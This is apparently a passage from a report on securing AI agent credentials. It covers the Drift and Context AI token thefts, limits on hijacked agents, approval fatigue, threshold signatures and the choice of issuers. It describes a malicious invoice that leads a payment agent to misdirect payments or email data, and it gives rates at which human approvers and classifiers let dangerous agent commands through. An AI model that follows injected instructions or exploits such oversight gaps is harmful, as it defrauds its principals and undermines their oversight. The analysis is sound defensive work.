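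Even a truthful report doesn't show that the agent is honest, because the retailer could approve a system prompt that tells agent 17 to dispute every bill. A match shows the freight company only that nobody has changed the agent since the retailer approved it.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A thief who steals an agent's tokens doesn't need to deceive the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each company authorised the connection through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

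Salesloft, quoted in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, says intruders had access to its GitHub account, which held its code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that between 8 August and at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and the thieves didn't exploit any flaw in it.

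CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". A Google analyst said a single token stolen from Salesloft let the thieves reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

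| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | He copies the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare about the theft |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

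Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. But the attackers had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens.

The first revocation also didn't cover everything. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel each key at the service concerned. The stolen records also contained credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

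Salesforce had issued the tokens for its own service, so Salesloft wasn't the issuer. But Drift stored tokens for hundreds of companies in one place, which gave a thief roughly the reach of a hacked CA. Arranging certificate authorities or endorsements differently wouldn't have helped, because all of those companies had authorised Drift. Tying the tokens to a private key would have helped only if the thieves couldn't also use that key. Cloudflare recommends that companies restrict the network addresses such connections can come from.

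### Context AI and Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 began with one employee's consent. Context AI offered a workspace where AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder broke into its cloud systems in March. The company closed those systems and informed one customer. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company.

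Vercel had never been a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack started at Context AI. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and eventually read settings that Vercel's customers had stored for their websites. Customers hadn't marked these settings as sensitive, but some could contain passwords or API keys, so Vercel told affected customers to replace them. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

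In their statements, Vercel and Context AI each emphasize the other's part in the failure, but they agree on the main sequence of events. Closing Context AI's servers didn't protect Vercel, because the thief already had a copy of a token that still worked. The employee's consent was also genuine, but it covered far more access than a tool for writing presentations was likely to need.

### Limits that work on a hijacked agent

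A hijacked agent keeps its credentials, so the remaining protection has to come from limits on what those credentials allow. Attenuation helps only if someone chooses a narrow limit, which also reduces what a thief can do with a stolen token. Suppose the freight company's chat agent looks up one customer record at a time and never needs more than 200 a day. If the database enforces that limit, a thief with the agent's token would need 250 days to copy 50,000 records, whereas the Cloudflare intruder made his copy in three minutes.

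ATI's rule against bulk exports made no measurable difference in the experiment because most of the models refused such requests anyway. The Drift thieves sent their queries straight to Salesforce, where no model could refuse them, so only a rule at the database could have stopped the theft.

Checks on each action also helped when ATI's agents were willing to do the wrong thing. The rule against changing another organisation's records stopped most such attempts, but some got through because the rule applied only when the agent used the database's write tool. The rule against repeated transactions relied on a transaction number, which some models left out. A stricter service would refuse any transaction without a number.

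Payments need several checks, because each catches a different fraud:

| What the malicious invoice asks for | At most $5,000 per payment | Only accounts on an approved list | Amount must match an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $60 for the pallets, paid into a stranger's account | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| $4,900 for the pallets, paid to the pallet firm's approved account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
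| An email to the fraudster with the retailer's supplier list | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The last row shows that agent 17 can do damage without spending anything. If it doesn't need to email strangers while it processes invoices, the retailer should disable that tool until the job is finished.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

The retailer could also have a person approve each action. Some data now support NIST's worry that people approve by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

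In a more informative test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a secondary source. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse over time. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that people read a whole plan more carefully than a long series of small requests.

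Anthropic has an interest in these results because it used them to justify making automated checks the default. In a blog post about the change, Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the checks still let 11% of the commands through. An attacker may also get several tries, and if each has an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 69% of the time.

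Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, a sandbox that restricts what the agent's tools can reach. The sandbox avoids the constant requests, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

The retailer should ask the manager for approval less often. If agent 17 makes 200 payments a week and four go to new accounts, the manager could approve those four and let software check the rest against orders. The request should show the payee, account and amount exactly as the bank will receive them, because a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as import duty. Before approving a new account, the manager should call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, since the fraudster may have put his own number on the invoice.

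## Does requiring several independent issuers help?

A low spending limit can reduce the damage from a hijacked agent, but someone who takes over an issuer can set any limit. The freight company could therefore require two of three issuers to confirm that agent 17's key belongs to the retailer. The three might be a government company register, a commercial CA and the retailer's bank. An attacker who took over one of them would still need confirmation from a second.

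The three issuers can sign separately, or each can hold part of a single signing key.

### Separate signatures

With separate signatures, the freight company keeps all three issuers' public keys and accepts agent 17 if at least two issuers have signed the same statement about it. In general, this scheme requires signatures from at least k of n named issuers. The company can see which issuer signed each statement, so it would notice if the bank and the register named different owners.

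In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on software packages for robots, not on agent credentials. A customer might want the manufacturer and a regulator to also approve a package before a robot installs it. Going from one signature to three enlarged the signature file from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made checking 2.46 times slower, but checking still took well under a millisecond per package.

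The researchers also ran 15,000 simulated attacks and stopped the same share whether they required one, two or three signatures. This doesn't tell us much, because the attacker never had the key of a signer that the robot still trusted. Requiring several signatures is meant to protect against that kind of theft, but the preprint offers only an informal argument that the thief would have to forge the missing signatures.

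The software must also check that the signatures come from different signers. Qin and colleagues' formula counts valid signatures without requiring different keys, so a program that followed it literally would let a thief sign twice with one stolen key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) rules this out in a system where several named people must approve restarting a halted agent. In Fernandez's own simulation, which required two signers, all 2,000 attempts with a single key failed.

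If a thief steals the register's key, the freight company can delete the matching public key and require both remaining issuers until it finds a replacement. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, but every other relying party has to make the same change. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that in their design an operator has to remove the key from every robot's controller separately.

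### A split key

With a split key, the whole group has one public key, and each issuer holds a share of the private key. A toy version for two out of three uses a straight line. If the private key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is 7 + 5x. The register gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 12. The CA gets the height at x = 2, which is 17, and the bank gets the height at x = 3, which is 22.

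Any two points determine the line, so the register and the CA could work out its height at zero: 2 × 12 − 1 × 17 = 7. With only one point, the height at zero could be any number. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that nobody can learn anything about the key from a single share. To require three issuers, they use a curve that takes three points to determine.

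The issuers can sign without ever putting the key together. Each makes a partial signature with its own share, and software combines these using the same weights, here 2 and −1. Whoever drew the line would know the whole key, so the issuers should generate the key jointly.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies one such method. The signers exchange two rounds of messages to produce a signature that can look like an ordinary one. An earlier draft, *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022), describes signatures compatible with an existing standard, so the freight company's software might not need any changes.

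*Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues, 2018), a design that predates today's agents, adds privacy. A user collects partial credentials from enough authorities and merges them into one. The authorities can sign private details without seeing them, and relying parties can't link two uses of the same credential. Checking a credential took about 10 milliseconds, and collecting one from ten authorities around the world took about 600 milliseconds.

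| | Separate signatures | Split key |
|---|---|---|
| What the freight company sees | Who signed, and what | One signature from the group |
| Who decides how many must sign | The freight company | The group |
| What a thief can do with one issuer's secret | Make one signature, which isn't enough | Make one partial signature, which isn't enough |
| Who has to act after the theft | Every relying party | The group |
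| What a forgery reveals | Which issuers' keys the thief used | Only that enough shares were misused |

If the freight company distrusts the bank, it can't tell from the group's signature whether the bank took part. But the group can recover from a theft without involving the freight company. Known techniques let the group replace all the shares and keep the same public key, provided the honest members delete their old ones. Without regular replacement, a thief could steal one share in January and another in October, then use them together.

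### The chance that two out of three fail

Suppose an attacker compromises each issuer in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that he gets the register and the CA but not the bank is p × p × (1 − p). There are three such pairs, and he could also get all three issuers, so the chance that he gets at least two is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.03%. With a single issuer, the chance is 1%, so requiring two out of three makes a forgery about 34 times less likely. For any k and n, the formula is:

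P(at least k compromised) = sum over i from k to n of C(n,i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i issuers out of n. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for agent issuers.

Which issuers the freight company accepts matters as much as requiring two of them. If it accepted any two of 100 CAs, each with the 0.1% risk used earlier, an attacker would have about a 0.46% chance of being able to take over at least two. That is much lower than the 9.5% from accepting any one of the 100, but higher than the 0.1% from relying on one named CA.

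### Issuers that fail together

The three issuers might all run the same software, so that one flaw opens all of them. They might all be in one country, where a single court order could make them certify a false agent. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a shared cause has a probability c of 0.1% a year. If q is the chance of enough independent failures, the total risk is:

c + (1 − c) × q

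| Rule | Independent failures only | With a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1% | 1.10% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 3.07% |
| Two of three | 0.030% | 0.130% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Under the two-out-of-three rule, the shared cause now accounts for about three quarters of the risk, and the total risk is still about one eighth of that with a single issuer. Moving to three out of five cuts the independent risk by a factor of 30 but lowers the total only from 0.130% to 0.101%. The freight company would reduce its risk more by replacing one issuer with another that uses different software in a different country.

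DigiNotar had eight CA servers, and one intruder took over all of them. A company that splits its root key among five of its own offices has a similar weakness. The split protects against someone who steals one office's share, but not against the company's management or a court with power over the company.

Issuers can also depend on the same evidence. If all three confirm the retailer's identity by looking at lampshop.example's DNS records, an attacker who changes those records gets three genuine signatures. He could also get them by deceiving the one employee who has the retailer's passwords for all three issuers.

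Requiring an outside signature as well as one from the company's own CA could add protection. In the federation that Nguyen and Husain tested, each organisation's agents needed only the signature of that organisation's CA. If the freight company also required the bank's signature, a thief who had only Lampshop CA's key couldn't create a false agent. However, if the bank signs whatever Lampshop CA has signed, the thief can get the second signature by sending the bank a request. The bank has to check with the retailer some other way, perhaps by calling the manager.

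The retailer, not these issuers, decides what agent 17 may spend. It can also require more than one signer for its own grants, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation. For example, a grant above 5,000 dollars might be valid only if both the manager and the finance director sign it.

### Outages and refusals

An agent can't get a new credential if too many issuers are offline. Suppose each is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the others:

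| Rule | Issuers needed to forge a credential | Issuers needed to block one | Time when outages block an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 5.9% |

If a credential needs signatures from k of n issuers, an attacker must compromise k issuers to forge one and n − k + 1 to block one from being issued. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of issuers, raising k makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

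Requiring signatures from two out of three issuers does better than relying on a single issuer on both counts, but only if the retailer enrols with all three. If it enrols with only two to save money, agent 17 is stopped 4% of the time, because an outage at either issuer stops it. Short-lived credentials make these outages more noticeable, since an agent that renews every half hour needs at least two signatures 48 times a day.

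The same choice comes up when the agents themselves sign. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), a group of agents must sign a common answer, and the protocol stops if too few of them do. This prevents a few faulty agents from approving an answer on their own, but the user may get no answer.

### How many issuers should it take to revoke?

If agent 17 has credentials from all three issuers and the freight company requires two, the company will still accept the agent after one issuer withdraws its credential. With a split key there is only one credential, so the group has to agree to revoke it or wait for it to expire. In both cases, the participants need a separate rule for emergencies.

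Suppose someone steals agent 17's key and the retailer reports it to all three issuers. The CA confirms the report in five minutes and the bank in an hour. The register is closed overnight and takes twelve hours. At 100 calls a second, the thief can make:

| Issuers needed to revoke | Delay | Calls before revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| Two | 1 hour | 360,000 |
| All three | 12 hours | 4.32 million |

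Letting any one issuer revoke a credential is by far the fastest option, but it gives each issuer a veto. With the 1% risk above, there is about a 3% chance each year that an attacker controls at least one of the three issuers and can shut down every agent they certify. A government could also shut down these agents through the register.

One compromise is to let any issuer suspend agent 17, but to end the suspension after an hour unless another issuer confirms it. A hostile issuer could keep starting new suspensions, so the rule should also limit how many each issuer may impose. During a suspension, the freight company could still answer the agent's price enquiries.

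The rule for restarting an agent can be stricter than the rule for stopping it. The retailer could let any manager stop agent 17 and, as in Fernandez's system, require two to restart it. The retailer should also be able to withdraw its own grant without asking any issuer.

### Identity from authorities, conduct from peers

Certificate authorities can establish who owns each agent and peers can report how it behaves, so it is natural to combine them. Reid and colleagues recommend tying agents to verified owners so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all come from one owner. They report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Without a link to owners, a fraudster with 88 agents, roughly the average per owner there, could make their endorsements appear to come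 from 88 independent customers.

This largely prevents Sybil attacks that use cheap accounts, but two real firms can still agree to endorse each other, and a hacker can still take over a trusted broker. A fraudster could also register twenty shell companies, although that costs more than opening twenty accounts. A compromised CA can now certify a thousand owners who don't exist, so part of the peer network's risk has moved to the CA.

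Honest reports can mislead too. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight and criticism too little when they combine reports about an agent. A platform might therefore need to reward people for reporting bad experiences. Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for this bias.

A public ledger could store both the owners' identities and the reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or a tool call is safe.

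*PANDA* (2026), a design for groups of agents, has peers rather than a central CA check identity. An existing member certifies a newcomer after seeing proof of identity outside the system, and each agent chooses whose certifications to start from and how many steps to follow. However, one careless member can certify a fraudster, and every agent whose chosen path includes that member will then accept the fraudster.

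Another possibility is to require stronger evidence for riskier tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, reversible tasks on the basis of membership, a safety certificate or a good reputation. For sensitive systems, an agent would get access only for the task at hand and might also need approval from a person or a third party. This approval protects against an agent that has genuine credentials but has been manipulated by a prompt injection, whereas more signatures on its identity would not.

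### Competing issuers

In NANDA, the index that links agent registries, relying parties can choose which issuers to accept. Raskar and colleagues suggest that they could also demand at least two independent audits or check an issuer's reputation score. If an issuer becomes careless, a relying party such as the freight company can stop accepting it without waiting for anyone else.

Competition among issuers works well only if the freight company checks them, because the retailer chooses and pays the issuer while the freight company bears the loss from a bad certificate. The retailer therefore has reason to prefer an issuer that asks few questions. Most small carriers won't investigate issuers and will use their software's default list, much as web users do. Whoever writes that list then has the power that the single root had, although a carrier can at least change the list.

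| Combination | What it prevents | Who can now cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CAs verify owners, peers report conduct | One owner posing as many customers | A CA that invents owners |
| Members verify newcomers | Exclusion by one central CA | A careless member |
| Relying parties choose issuers | Forced reliance on one issuer | Whoever writes the default list |
| A committee approves registrars below one root | One official admitting a bad registrar | Whoever holds the root's key |

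The last row describes OpenAgenet. Xu acknowledges that a thief with the Root's key can still sign for a false agent, no matter how many committee members must vote to approve a registrar. Splitting that key among independent organisations would protect against the theft of a single secret, but not against dishonest members taking over the committee.

### Who might issue agent credentials?

Governments already know which companies exist and who directs them. An EU regulation called eIDAS also provides for official lists of trusted issuers. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) suggests adapting these lists to agents, but leaves open who would appoint the issuers and under what law. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signing agents' mandates through trust services that European law already recognises, and sets out a plan for evaluating this. Foreign companies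 might hesitate to depend on a European system, as they might with a root in Beijing.

The companies that run agents could vouch for them instead. In a draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026, agent providers act as trust anchors and take responsibility for the agents they manage. A provider knows which software is running and can stop it quickly. But it would be judging its own paying customers, and it might prefer its own agents to a rival's.

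Payment networks have a more direct interest in preventing fraud, since it can cost them money and drive away merchants. Blackburn and colleagues mention Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. But a payment network has less reason to help an agent that only exchanges shipping documents. The network might also charge merchants for a service they can't easily avoid.

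Some commercial issuers are already in business. DigiCert, which also sells web certificates, describes short-lived certificates for agents in its *AI Agent Trust Overview*. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the identity company Indicio issues verifiable credentials directly to agents. Both companies have reputations to protect, but an issuer that charges for each approval loses revenue whenever it rejects an applicant.

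A non-profit issuer wouldn't have that conflict. Let's Encrypt showed that one could work for websites by offering free certificates that software could request and install automatically. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues found that agents have no equivalent, and that no single party has the standing to bring everyone together or a way to pay for it. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to do the same for agents it doesn't control. People who run agents on their own computers may have no issuer. Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government funding, but report that none has taken on the task.

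The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, has since become the host of the Agent Name Service standard, but hosting a standard is different from running a free issuer that most relying parties accept.

Let's Encrypt has an easier job than an issuer for agents would. It only checks who controls a domain, which costs almost nothing. An issuer for agents would also have to check who would pay the freight company's bill, and someone would have to fund that check for every new applicant.

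### For and against a public issuer

The best argument for public funding is that the benefits are spread widely. If most agents had a credential tied to a real owner, every relying party could resist Sybil attacks more easily, but no single freight company would gain enough to pay for everyone's checks. A public issuer could also serve a sole trader whose fees wouldn't cover a commercial issuer's costs. And a company register is the natural authority on whether a company exists, whoever signs the agent's certificate.

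The main objection is privacy. If every agent has to carry its owner's legal name, companies can compare records and work out which suppliers the retailer uses. A public issuer that answers online status checks could also see these dealings, as CAs could with OCSP.

Cryptography can prevent much of it. *AI Identity* describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential's other contents, and can stop relying parties from linking the agent's visits. But then the freight company can't recognise the customer who cheated it last week, and the broker can't attach a report to that customer. A different pseudonym for each relying party would let the freight company remember its own customers while making it harder for companies to combine their records. Peers' reports would still need some link between the pseudonyms, and whoever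 held that link could reveal it.

A public issuer can also shut people out. Reid and colleagues note that existing methods of limiting each person to one account often depend on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which some honest people don't have. A government could refuse a political opponent. Like break-ins, refusals can have shared causes, so requiring two out of three issuers doesn't help someone whom all three reject for lacking the same document.

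Losing the public credential is an inconvenience if relying parties accept alternatives, but if every carrier and bank demands it, the issuer can put the sole trader out of business. If a freight company accepts payment in advance instead, he can still get his lamps delivered.
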